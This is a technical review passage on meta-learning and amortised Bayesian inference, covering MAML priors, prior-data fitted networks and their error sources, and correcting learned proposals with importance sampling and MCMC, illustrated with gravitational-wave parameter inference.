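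If MAML learns a prior from its training tasks, one could choose the prior by choosing the tasks. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as the set containing AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. An earlier Bayesian program by Yang and Piantadosi learns such rules from a handful of strings, using a prior that favours short definitions. McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from a similar prior and ran MAML on them for 25,000 rounds with a recurrent network that predicts the next symbol.

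On 56 test languages, the resulting network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian program, while an ordinary network needed roughly ten times as many. The resulting network took at most five minutes per language, while the program took between one minute and seven days. The network could also learn from 8.6 million words of English spoken to children, which was too much data for the program. On this English data, meta-training lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, only slightly, from 19.75 to 19.66.

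To check whether the network had acquired the intended prior, McCoy and Griffiths removed recursion (unlimited repetition) from the training languages. The network then did worse on test languages that need recursion, as expected if it had learned the prior. The results on English were less clear. Networks with the full prior expected repeated sentences more strongly, but removing the component meant to cause this made no difference.

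Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose instead that meta-training teaches the network reusable mechanisms, such as a counter. They built a set of 5,000 languages and sampled mostly simple ones for some networks and mostly complex ones for others. If the networks had learned the sampling distribution as a prior, those trained on mostly complex languages should have generalised worse, but there was no clear difference. Training on a single language that requires counting helped as much as training on all 5,000. This also counts against the prior explanation, because a learner whose prior gave all its probability to one language could not learn any other.

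A type of recurrent network that can't count gained nothing from meta-training, which also supports this explanation. The recursion test is compatible with it too, since a network that never encounters recursion is less likely to develop the mechanism for it. However, Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the networks for counters. Their results also don't contradict the theorem for linear models, which concerns a prior over weights and doesn't require that prior to match the distribution from which the training languages came.

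In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that the network's objective when learning a new language doesn't include the prior. The original experiments stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When they continued for about 50 passes, the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with many possible strings. A Bayesian learner doesn't overfit merely because it computes for longer. One could count early stopping as part of the prior, but then the number of steps has to suit the amount of data, as in the example of estimating a mean. MAML doesn't determine that number.

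They also criticise the original accuracy score, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, the meta-trained network got a perfect score after 1,000 examples. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only for strings with up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any length. Recurrent networks of this type can represent the rule, so the architecture doesn't explain the failure. Well and colleagues tested one of the 40 published networks. Only about one string in five million from this language has more than 38 As, so the failure matters more for the claim that the network learned the rule than for its accuracy on typical strings.

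### Which limits hold for MAML and its variants

More meta-training improves the starting point but does not change the inner loop's fixed procedure. In the example, unlimited training finds the correct prior mean, but the step still moves halfway. Deep networks are less limited, because the outer loop's log score is lowest at the exact posterior predictive distribution, and a gradient step might produce that distribution from suitable starting weights. Finn, Xu and Levine cite a universality result by Finn and Levine, according to which MAML is as general as recurrent networks that learn within their activations. This result concerns what a sufficiently deep network can represent, so training may still fail to find the right weights. A network that did reach the exact answer this way would be using the gradient step as a general-purpose computation, which need not be a MAP estimate.

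With more computation on a query, plain MAML converges to the maximum-likelihood fit, which ignores the prior. Variants that include a prior in the inner objective can converge to a result that takes the prior into account. Bayesian MAML can converge to the posterior under its explicit prior, but only if the number of particles also keeps growing. Amortised Bayesian meta-learning converges at best to a good normal approximation of the posterior.

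As data accumulate, the amortisation error of a single step of size 0.5 in the example approaches 0.125 nats rather than zero. If the inner loop runs until it converges, the error in the predictions does go to zero, though a single value of $\mu$ never matches the posterior over $\mu$, however narrow that becomes. The language experiments suggest that large networks with a limited number of passes can also retain an error. On the language AB, AABB and so on, the loss per symbol was 0.033 above the lowest possible value after 1,000 training strings and still 0.022 above it after 100,000.

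## Meta-learned predictors that never compute a posterior

MAML adapts a network to a new task with a few steps of gradient descent on the task's data. Memory-based meta-learning does not prescribe a learning procedure. Gradient descent changes the weights only during training. On a new task the weights stay fixed, and the network stores what it learns from the observations in its activations. It outputs only a prediction of the next observation, so it never has to represent the posterior over the task's unknown parameters. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) are transformers that apply the same idea to a whole dataset at once. For both methods, the exact posterior predictive distribution minimises the training objective, and trained networks come close to it where researchers can compute it. The remaining errors are concentrated on a small share of inputs, and further training reduces them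 only slowly.

### Why predicting the next observation is enough

As in neural posterior estimation, training draws a parameter $\theta$, such as the bias of a coin, from the prior and uses it to simulate data, here a sequence of observations $x_1,\dots,x_T$. The network predicts each observation from the earlier ones and is trained to minimise the total log loss of these predictions.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive what this procedure converges to if it reaches its minimum. Let $\pi(x_{1:T})$ be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence, which is the product of its successive predictions. The loss depends on the observations but not on $\theta$, so averaging over tasks sums $\theta$ out:

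$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_{x_{1:T}}P(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)\log\pi(x_{1:T})=-\sum_{x_{1:T}}P(x_{1:T})\log\pi(x_{1:T})=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi).$$

Here $P(x_{1:T})$ is the probability of the sequence averaged over the prior. The entropy $H(P)$ doesn't depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when $\pi=P$. Each prediction then equals the corresponding conditional probability under $P$, which is the posterior predictive distribution:

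$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

The posterior enters this formula through the training data. Suppose training uses 6,000 coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 3,000 of them land heads on the first flip, and coins that favour heads are overrepresented among them in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. About 2,000 of the 3,000 land heads again. A network that learns this frequency predicts heads with probability 2/3, which matches the exact answer, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). Of the 2,000 coins with two heads, about 1,500 land heads a third time, which gives 3/4.

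Unlike the loss in neural posterior estimation, this loss does not use $\theta$, so training also works on real sequences whose parameters are unknown, provided there are enough sequences.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler version of the argument, based on a theorem Aitchison proved in 1975. In its example, a biologist has measured three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm and wants to predict the length of the next one. Lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the average lengths of different species are normally distributed with mean 10 cm and standard deviation 3 cm. The exact prediction is a normal distribution with mean 13.8 cm and standard deviation 2.3 cm. The mean is below the sample average of 14.3 cm because of the prior, and the standard deviation is above 2 cm because the species' average is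 still uncertain. A network trained on many simulated species has to learn both corrections, because the log loss penalises missing either.

A trained network can match the exact posterior predictive distribution only if it can represent that distribution and training finds the right weights. Binz and colleagues do not see the first condition as a problem, because wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem that guarantees the second, so the case for it rests on experiments.

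### What the network keeps in memory

Ortega and colleagues describe a recurrent network as a function that takes the latest observation and the current memory state, and returns a prediction and a new memory state:

$$(\pi_t,m_t)=f(x_{t-1},m_{t-1}).$$

An optimal predictor must hold a sufficient statistic in its memory, which is a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the future. For coin flips, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. Ten flips can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 counts of heads, so an ideal predictor needs just 11 states at that point. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like that of the ideal predictor.

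*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 problems with known optimal solutions. In ten, a recurrent network predicted coin flips, three-way outcomes, waiting times or normally distributed numbers. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines, where each pull earns a reward and also reveals something about that machine. After training on 20-step sequences, the networks behaved almost identically to the optimal solutions. All ten training runs for each problem converged to this behaviour. In the plotted examples, the networks also did well on 30-step sequences.

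They also asked whether the networks perform the same computation as the optimal solutions. They trained a separate network to translate memory states into the optimal solution's states, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. This worked well, but translating in the opposite direction was less accurate on some problems, probably because the recurrent networks store more information than they need. For example, "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" lead to the same counts but may lead to different memory states, and a translator that receives only the counts has no information about which state to produce. Discarding irrelevant details doesn't improve a network's log loss.

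Similar memory states are weak evidence on their own, because untrained networks often scored well on this measure too. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. The match between outputs is better evidence. This match depends on the network having enough memory. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the last few observations, performance fell sharply.

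These problems favour the method because the optimal solution needs to store only two to four numbers. Mikulik and colleagues note that in harder problems the network may be unable to represent the optimal solution, or training may not reach it.

### Solomonoff induction as a training prior

The log-loss argument works for any prior that one can sample from, including very broad ones. Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computer programs that reproduce the data, uses such a prior. In principle, one samples from it by feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, so a program of $\ell$ bits has prior probability $2^{-\ell}$.

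The prior favours simple explanations. Ortega and colleagues give the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, which could continue with 5, or with 29 if it follows the polynomial $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$. If the shortest program for counting is 10 bits shorter than the shortest one for the polynomial, counting gets 1,024 times as much prior probability.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues applied meta-learning to this prior by training networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. Exact Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a program that has produced nothing so far will ever produce anything. In practice, researchers have to stop each program after a limited time, so the network learns to approximate a restricted version of Solomonoff induction. Success on the coin problems therefore doesn't measure how close a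 network comes to full Solomonoff induction, whose exact predictions nobody can compute.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). A PFN takes a table of labelled examples and a new row, and outputs a distribution over the new row's label. Its designers specify the prior by writing a program that generates artificial datasets.

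*SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) describes a common design. Each layer first combines information across the columns of a row and then across the labelled rows of a column. Neither operation depends on the order of the rows, so the network's predictions don't either. A recurrent network has to learn to ignore row order. For numerical labels, the network outputs a histogram, which can represent skewed or multi-peaked predictions.

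Neural processes, a related family, learn their prior from real tasks. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, point out that the same weights encode the prior and perform inference. With few training tasks, the prior overfits, and restricting it also restricts inference. Their method separates the prior from inference by computing an explicit approximate posterior over the weights of a second network. A PFN avoids this overfitting because it can be trained on as many generated datasets as needed, but its prior is only as realistic as the program that generates them.

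### Three sources of error in a deployed network

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide the error of a PFN in use into three parts. They measure error as the extra log loss compared with someone who knows the true probabilities for each task. Three coin examples illustrate the parts:

- Context error comes from having limited data, and even exact inference has it. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, it averages 0.19 nats before the first flip and 0.04 nats after ten flips.
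- Amortisation error, as before, is the network's divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution. If the network predicts heads with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3 after one head, its error in that situation is 0.009 nats.
- Prior error arises when real tasks differ from the artificial ones. If the prior contains only coins that land heads at least half the time, and the real coin does so 30% of the time, the closest coin in the prior is a fair one. Predicting with that coin costs 0.08 nats per flip, however many flips one has observed.

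In the full formula, $\lambda$ is the share of real tasks that the prior could have generated:

$$\text{error}=\text{coverage}+\lambda\,(\text{amortisation}+\text{context}+\text{transport})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}.$$

The coverage, transport and off-support terms make up the prior error. Coverage is the distance from each real task to the closest task in the prior, as in the biased-coin example. Transport is positive if the tasks on which the network does badly are more common in use than in training. The off-support term compares the network with the closest task in the prior and is negative if the network generalises beyond the prior. Training directly targets only the amortisation error.

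### Comparison with 24 Markov chains per task

Measuring the amortisation error requires the exact answer. Müller and colleagues compared their networks with exact or sampled answers, but only on small problems. According to Hülskamp and colleagues, the MCMC reference in that work did worse than the network it was meant to check, so it could not reveal small errors in the network.

Current PFNs for tables use priors that generate data from random causal graphs with unobserved variables. MCMC isn't feasible for these priors, so Hülskamp and colleagues built a simpler one. A small random network with two hidden layers turned four features into the probability of one of two labels. The features came either from a normal distribution or from the generator of TabICL, a PFN for tables. They trained PFNs on this prior and tested them on 512 tasks for each size of the random network, with between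 4 and 4,096 labelled rows.

For each task, they ran 24 Markov chains with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps each. Adding chains beyond about 12 hardly improved the reference. The reference predicted labels slightly better than the PFN, by a margin that depended on how often the PFN's training had included datasets of the same size.

Most of the error came from a few inputs near the boundary between the two labels. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total KL divergence in datasets with 64 rows, and over 80% in datasets with 1,024 rows or more. The worst 10% of tasks accounted for at most a third, so the difficult inputs were spread across many datasets.

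With more data, the network's errors grew relative to the remaining uncertainty in the reference. For the version trained evenly on all table sizes, the network's KL divergence from the pooled chains was 1.7 times a single chain's at 64 rows and 5.5 times at 4,096 rows. At 4,096 rows, the network's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs, and it was less confident than it should have been. Yet its predictions were almost perfectly calibrated on average, so a calibration check would have missed these errors.

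The reference isn't exact either. Its chains disagree most near the boundary, where it is hard to tell whether the PFN or the reference is wrong on a given input. In a regression version of the test, the PFN predicted better than the reference on the largest datasets, because pooling the chains made the reference's predictions too wide. In the classification test, however, the PFN's total error was several times larger than the reference's estimated error.

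### Disagreement between separately trained networks

For realistic priors there is no reference to check a network against, but separately trained networks can be compared with each other. Hülskamp and colleagues trained groups of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training data. If training always led to the exact answer, the networks would all agree.

The part of the error that comes from training on a limited number of datasets fell roughly in proportion to one over that number, as theory predicts. Disagreement between networks fell quickly at first but levelled off after about 10,000 training datasets. With further data, the share of predictions on which two networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing the network from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced this share from 7.5%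 to 5.9%. These figures come from real datasets, so they also reflect differences between the prior and reality, but artificial data gave the same pattern.

Averaging the networks' predictions removes part of the error. If $\bar q$ is the average of the predictions $q_1,\dots,q_K$ and $p$ is the exact answer, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)+\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\log\bar q-\frac1K\sum_k\log q_k\Big].$$

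The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if all the networks make the same prediction. Suppose two networks predict heads with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8 when the exact answer is 2/3. Their average error is 0.026 nats. Averaging their predictions gives 0.75, which has an error of 0.017 nats. The disagreement between networks measures the error that averaging removes, but not the error they share. If both networks predicted 0.75, their disagreement would be zero, but each would still have an error of 0.017 nats.

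On 30 real classification datasets, ensembles of four or eight networks improved the log score by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. With 1,000 rows of data, an ensemble of networks of one size did about as well as a single network of the next size up. Hülskamp and colleagues also tried averaging over slightly different weights near each trained network. This added at most 0.42% to the ensemble's gain, so most of the error that averaging can remove comes from differences between training runs.

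The gains persisted at full scale, where an ensemble of eight networks beat its average member on all 51 datasets of a standard benchmark. Each network had 27.5 million parameters and was trained for 27.5% as many steps as the published version of TabICLv2. On classification, the ensemble's rating was 1,552 and the published network's was 1,575, a difference within the margin of error. Because the eight networks can train in parallel, training took about 0.37 times as long as for the published network. However, the ensemble used 2.2 times as many training steps in total, and each query needs eight passes instead of one.

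Fortini and colleagues (2026) call it a category error to treat uncertainty about a PFN's weights as uncertainty about the task. Hülskamp and colleagues reply that the two are separate and both matter. A posterior over coin biases describes the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, while the spread between networks describes errors in computing the prediction. Methods that examine a single network can't detect that spread.

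### Accuracy against an enumerated posterior

SelectPFN instead infers which of a dataset's many variables influence the outcome. It outputs the posterior probability that each one does. The simulator records which variables it used, and these records serve as labels for training the network with the log loss.

Luo tested this on 2,000 tasks with 6 to 12 candidate variables and a prior over smooth functions. Twelve variables have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Luo could compute the exact posterior by enumeration, which avoids the doubts about MCMC references.

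| Network | Average error in probability | Excess log loss in prediction (nats) | Same variables selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 25,000 steps | 0.047 | 0.036 | 78% |
| Smaller, 100,000 steps | 0.037 | 0.024 | 82% |
| Larger, 80,000 steps | 0.028 | 0.016 | 85% |

The last column gives the share of tasks in which the network and the exact posterior assigned a probability above one half to the same variables. Variables with an exact probability near one half, between 0.4 and 0.6, made up 5% of the variables but accounted for 44% of the disagreements.

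All three measures improve with more training and a larger network, as expected if the method has a training limit. But three networks are too few to tell whether the error would go to zero or level off above it. The results are compatible with the persistent disagreement between PFNs, because the average error can keep falling while errors on a few unusual inputs remain.

### Evidence that transformers depart from Bayesian inference

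When the order of observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's current prediction equals its expected next prediction. This martingale property provides a test of Bayesian behaviour that needs no reference answer. After one head, the exact probability of heads is 2/3. It rises to 3/4 if the second flip is heads and falls to 1/2 if it is tails, so the expected next prediction is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A network that starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails has an expected next prediction of 0.7, so it fails the test.

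Hülskamp and colleagues report that Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to large language models and found violations. The models therefore don't perform exact inference for data whose order is irrelevant. They might still approximate Bayesian inference under a different prior, since order matters in most text. A predictor can also pass the test without performing exact inference. For example, one that uses the frequency of heads so far as its probability of heads on the next flip passes from the first flip onwards.

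If a network's predictions are coherent, one can recover the posterior by repeatedly sampling the next flip from its prediction and adding it to the data. The long-run frequency of heads is then a draw from the posterior over the coin's bias. Nagler and Rügamer (2025) used this idea to obtain posteriors from PFNs. Violations of the martingale property would distort the result, because errors can build up over a long simulated sequence.

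Raventós and colleagues (2023) found a different kind of departure in transformers trained on linear regression. With few distinct training tasks, the networks matched exact inference for a prior containing only those tasks. Once the number of tasks passed a threshold, they matched exact inference for the broader family from which the tasks came. In a coin version of this experiment, suppose every training coin has a bias of 0.3 or 0.7. After nine heads in ten flips, the exact prediction under this prior is 0.70, because the coin's bias is almost certainly 0.7. Under a uniform prior, it is 0.83. A network that predicted 0.83 would depart from exact inference under its training prior but be more useful on new coins.

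This result counts against the claim that training always leads to the posterior predictive distribution of the training data. Above the threshold, the networks had not reached the minimum of their training loss, which exact inference for the finite set of tasks would attain. The result is weaker evidence against PFNs, which draw new tasks throughout training. Their finite set of tasks is so large that it nearly matches the broader family, so memorising individual tasks would reduce the loss very little.

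### What happens as the dataset grows

Exact inference usually converges to the truth as data accumulate, if the prior allows for it, but a trained network might not. Nagler analysed this in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023). In Luo's summary, the bias of a PFN need not vanish unless its predictions are local, meaning that they depend increasingly on observations close to the query. For example, if the true relationship is a curve and the network always fits roughly a straight line through all the data, more observations make the line more precise but don't remove its bias.

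In a related result about the training loss, Luo proved that a network can have a very small average error and still fail on nearly all large datasets from one particular task. For example, a network might predict perfectly except when between 29% and 31% of 10,000 flips are heads. Under a uniform prior, only 2% of training sequences fall in this range, so the fault adds little to the average loss. But a coin with a bias of 0.3 produces such a sequence about 97% of the time. With a million flips, a range a tenth as wide would still include about 97% of that coin's sequences, but only 0.2% of training sequences.

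The result shows that such networks can exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. A smooth function fitted to the neighbouring frequencies would probably also be right in the gap. Luo concludes that any guarantee for a particular task has to come from the structure of the network, because the average loss can't provide it. Consistent with this, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) concluded that in PFNs that estimate treatment effects, the influence of the prior need not disappear as data accumulate.

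### The training, query and data limits for these predictors

Only the exact posterior predictive distribution minimises the objective, so training could in principle converge to it. Large enough networks can approximate that distribution on any bounded set of problems, and the tests on coins and on enumerable posteriors agree with the theory. Nobody has proved that gradient descent reaches the minimum. The disagreement between PFNs suggests that individual training runs stop short of it, at least at the sizes tested so far.

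A single network again has no query limit. An ensemble uses more computation per query, but adding members removes only the errors on which they differ and leaves the error they share.

Training controls the average error only for the dataset sizes it includes, so a predictor may be less accurate on larger ones. A recurrent network also has a fixed-size memory. The numbers of heads and tails are enough to summarise any number of coin flips, but many models have no fixed-length summary, so the network must eventually discard information that exact inference would use. A transformer can look back at every observation, but this takes more computation as the dataset grows. It can still use the observations badly, as the PFNs did when they were underconfident with 4,096 rows.

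## Using more computation per query to recover the exact posterior

A trained network's output can serve as the proposal distribution for a sampler that converges to the exact posterior as computation per query increases. The sampler corrects the network's output by evaluating the prior times the likelihood at each hidden state the network proposes. This works for networks that output a distribution over hidden states, but not for predictors such as PFNs. The number of evaluations needed depends on how far the network's output is from the posterior, and these evaluations can take up much of the time that amortisation saved.

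### Importance sampling with a learned proposal

Draw $n$ hidden states $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from the network's distribution $q(z\mid x)$. Self-normalised importance sampling estimates the posterior mean of any function $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid x]\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i f(z_i)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{p(z_i)\,p(x\mid z_i)}{q(z_i\mid x)}.$$

The weights are large for states that the network proposes too rarely and small for states it proposes too often. The numerator of each weight is the posterior probability times the unknown constant $P(x)$, which cancels when the weights are normalised. Before normalisation, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of $P(x)$.

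In the alarm example, the forward-KL fit proposes "both" far too often and sometimes proposes "neither", which is impossible. In units of $P(x)$, the weights are 1.9 for A alone, 1.9 for B alone, 0.19 for both and 0 for neither. A typical set of 100 draws contains 25 of A alone, 25 of B alone, 28 of both and 22 of neither, with total weights of 47.5, 47.5, 5.3 and 0. Dividing each total by their sum gives 0.47, 0.47, 0.05 and 0, which matches the exact posterior.

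Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent posterior draws that would give the same precision, and $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ is called the sample efficiency. For the forward-KL fit, the efficiency approaches 1/1.81, or about 55%, so 1,000 draws give about the same precision as 550 draws from the exact posterior.

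With the reverse-KL fit that treats A as certain, all the weights are equal, so the efficiency is 100%. But this fit never proposes "B alone", so drawing more samples doesn't correct the error, and the effective sample size doesn't reflect it.

Importance sampling converges to the exact posterior only if the proposal gives positive probability to every state the posterior allows, and it requires computing the prior, the likelihood and the proposal's own density. Che and Yang (2021), in *Meta-Learning an Inference Algorithm for Probabilistic Programs*, trained networks that read a model's description command by command and output a normal distribution for each hidden variable. The method guarantees a fast answer but not an accurate one, though importance sampling can correct the output because its density is simple. A network that turns random noise into samples through an arbitrary function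 usually has no computable density, so the importance weights cannot be calculated.

### How many draws it takes

As in reweighted wake-sleep, the number of draws needed grows roughly as the exponential of the forward KL. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that about this many draws are necessary and sufficient, provided the log weight varies little among states drawn from the posterior. Each nat that training removes from the forward KL therefore reduces the required number by a factor of about 2.7.

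Large problems are hard because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the divergence. Suppose 20 separate alarms have sounded, each with its own two causes, and the network uses the forward-KL fit for each. The total divergence is 20 × 0.52 = 10.4 nats, so importance sampling needs around 33,000 draws. With 100 alarms, each fitted just as well, it needs more than $10^{22}$.

The condition on the weights matters too. Suppose we try to repair the reverse-KL fit by taking a tenth of the proposals from the prior. Five draws are then too few, although the forward KL of 1.6 nats suggests they are enough, because "B alone" has a probability of 0.009 under the proposal and turns up only once in about 111 draws. When it does, its weight is 53 times $P(x)$. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that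 covers such cases: the number of draws must be large compared with the weight, in units of $P(x)$, of a typical state from the target distribution. Nearly half of the posterior is "B alone", so the repaired proposal needs many more than 53 draws.

With 50 draws, there is a 64% chance that "B alone" never appears. The sample efficiency then looks like about 92%, whereas its long-run value is 4%. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a related result about the estimated variance, a common check for convergence. For any tolerance, this check will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however many draws the problem needs. The sample size in their theorem is astronomically large, but they also saw the check wrongly indicate convergence within a million draws on a simple example with binomial distributions.

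They suggest measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs. This worked better in their examples, but they give a counterexample in which the proposal almost never draws a state that holds half of the target's probability. A check that uses only the states already drawn can't account for one that hasn't been drawn.

### Learned proposals for Markov chain Monte Carlo

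A network can also propose moves for a Markov chain, as in Stuhlmüller and colleagues' method. In the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, if the chain is at $z$ and the network proposes $z'$, the chain moves there with probability $\min(1,\,w(z')/w(z))$ and otherwise stays where it is. Here $w$ is the same weight as in importance sampling. Since $p(z\mid x)=w(z)\,q(z\mid x)/P(x)$, the probability of being at $z$ under the posterior and then moving to $z'$ is

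$$\frac{q(z\mid x)\,q(z'\mid x)\,\min\big(w(z),w(z')\big)}{P(x)}.$$

Swapping $z$ and $z'$ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance. If the current state is a draw from the posterior, the next one is too, however badly $q$ is trained. A poor network produces very uneven importance weights, so the chain rejects most proposals and moves slowly, but it still targets the exact posterior.

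With the forward-KL fit for the alarm, a chain at "A alone" proposes "B alone" a quarter of the time and always accepts, so it can move there directly, whereas Gibbs sampling has to pass through "both". With the reverse-KL fit, a chain that starts at "A alone" never reaches "B alone", so it doesn't converge to the posterior even though the accept-or-reject step preserves it. Alternating the network's proposals with Gibbs steps fixes this, because both kinds of step preserve the posterior and the Gibbs steps connect all the possible states.

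The argument assumes that the proposal stays fixed. A sampler that keeps training its network on the states it has visited can converge to the wrong distribution, even if each step on its own preserves the posterior. For example, if "A alone" and "B alone" are equally probable, a step that swaps them preserves the posterior, and so does a step that does nothing. But if the sampler swaps only when it is at "B alone", it ends up at "A alone" and stays there. The usual precaution is to stop adapting after a warm-up period and discard the earlier draws. Alternatively, the changes to the network can shrink towards zero, which preserves convergence under some further conditions.

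Adapting the proposal causes fewer problems in importance sampling. If each weight is computed with the density of the proposal that produced the draw, the weight's expected value is $P(x)$, whatever the earlier draws were. Each new proposal must still cover the posterior, and Chatterjee and Diaconis's estimate of the required sample size assumes a fixed proposal.

MCMC can also provide the training signal. *Amortised Inference Through One-Step Implicit Sampling* (Pauline, Tamogashev and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to match its own samples after a short MCMC run has refined them. Once MCMC no longer changes the distribution of these samples, the network is sampling from the posterior. The trained network needs one pass per sample and performed about as well as samplers that take many steps. But MCMC doesn't correct its errors at query time, so exactness again depends on training, and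 the convergence proof assumes idealised optimisation.

### Learned proposals for sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds hidden states in stages and weights them as it goes. Let $\gamma_t$ be the unnormalised target after stage $t$. When a proposal $q_t$ extends a partial state $z_{1:t-1}$ by $z_t$, the weight changes to

$$w_t=w_{t-1}\,\frac{\gamma_t(z_{1:t})}{\gamma_{t-1}(z_{1:t-1})\,q_t(z_t\mid z_{1:t-1})}.$$

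When the effective sample size gets too low, the algorithm resamples by copying partial states in proportion to their weights and dropping the rest. In the example with 20 alarms, it can process one alarm at a time, so each stage corrects only 0.52 nats instead of 10.4.

A sampler that works in stages can discard a partial state that later data would have favoured. Migliorini and Smyth's sampler for epidemics and wildfires reduces this risk by using a network to estimate how probable the later observations are. They proved that if the logarithm of this estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, each short step has an efficiency of at least about $e^{-4\varepsilon}$, apart from penalties for discrete time steps and for inconsistencies at observation times. Before those penalties, the guaranteed efficiency is about 67% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but only 2% when $\varepsilon$ is 1.

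The final target doesn't contain the network's estimate, so errors in the estimate make the sampler less efficient but don't change the distribution it approaches as the number of samples grows.

### Gravitational waves from merging black holes

When two black holes merge, detectors record a brief signal, from which physicists infer about 15 parameters, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) combined neural posterior estimation with importance sampling to infer these parameters. Their network, DINGO, is a normalising flow trained on simulated signals. For each real event, they drew 100,000 proposals from it and weighted them using the likelihood.

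For an event called GW151012, weighting reduced the average divergence between the network's distribution for one parameter and an MCMC reference from 0.0090 to 0.0007 nats. The sample efficiency was 12.5%. The estimate of $\log P(x)$ was about ten times as precise as one from nested sampling, a standard method for this quantity.

Dax and colleagues had to solve two problems with the proposal. First, the network had trouble learning the phase of the wave and often returned the prior for it, which greatly reduced the efficiency. They instead computed the likelihood on a grid of phases and drew the phase from the result. Second, the most accurate version of the network works iteratively and has no computable density, so they had to train a small extra flow to recover one.

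They then analysed 42 events with two models of the signal. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the more detailed one. On one GPU and 64 CPU cores, an analysis typically took less than an hour with the faster model and about ten hours with the more detailed one. Standard samplers would need several months per event with the more detailed model.

Some events had efficiencies below 1%, including GW200129, with 0.1% and 0.4%. The recording of that event contains a burst of detector noise, and possibly neither model describes the signal well. The proposal gave too little probability to parts of the posterior, and the estimate of $P(x)$ jumped whenever a draw landed in one of them. The efficiency was about 0.001% in a test on noise without any signal, and 0.006% on data that the team constructed to make the network output the posterior of a real event.

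Under ideal conditions, forward-KL training ensures that the network gives every possible state a nonzero probability. Dax and colleagues argue that this training guarantees coverage, but the probability can still be very small, which causes the same trouble at any realistic number of draws, as GW200129 shows. They recommend checking whether the estimate of $P(x)$ settles as the number of draws grows. For GW151012, they repeated the importance sampling with a proposal fitted to nested-sampling draws, and the two estimates of $\log P(x)$ differed by only 0.01. Agreement between proposals from different sources is better evidence of coverage than a high efficiency.

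An earlier attempt, *Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021), inferred only the position in the sky, and some of its proposals were too crude to correct efficiently. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) trained one network to handle any combination of three detectors. Its median efficiency on 48 real events was 4.2%, compared with 1.4% for a simpler network that requires all three. On simulated signals, the median fell from 26.9% with one detector to 3.3% with three, because more data make the posterior narrower and harder to match. Correction can therefore take more computation when the data are more informative.

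These efficiencies aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figures, which were obtained with only two detectors. Kofler and colleagues also report that the earlier study's likelihood contained an error, which probably lowered its efficiencies. The correction step converges to the posterior for whatever likelihood it is given, so it can't reveal a mistake of this kind.

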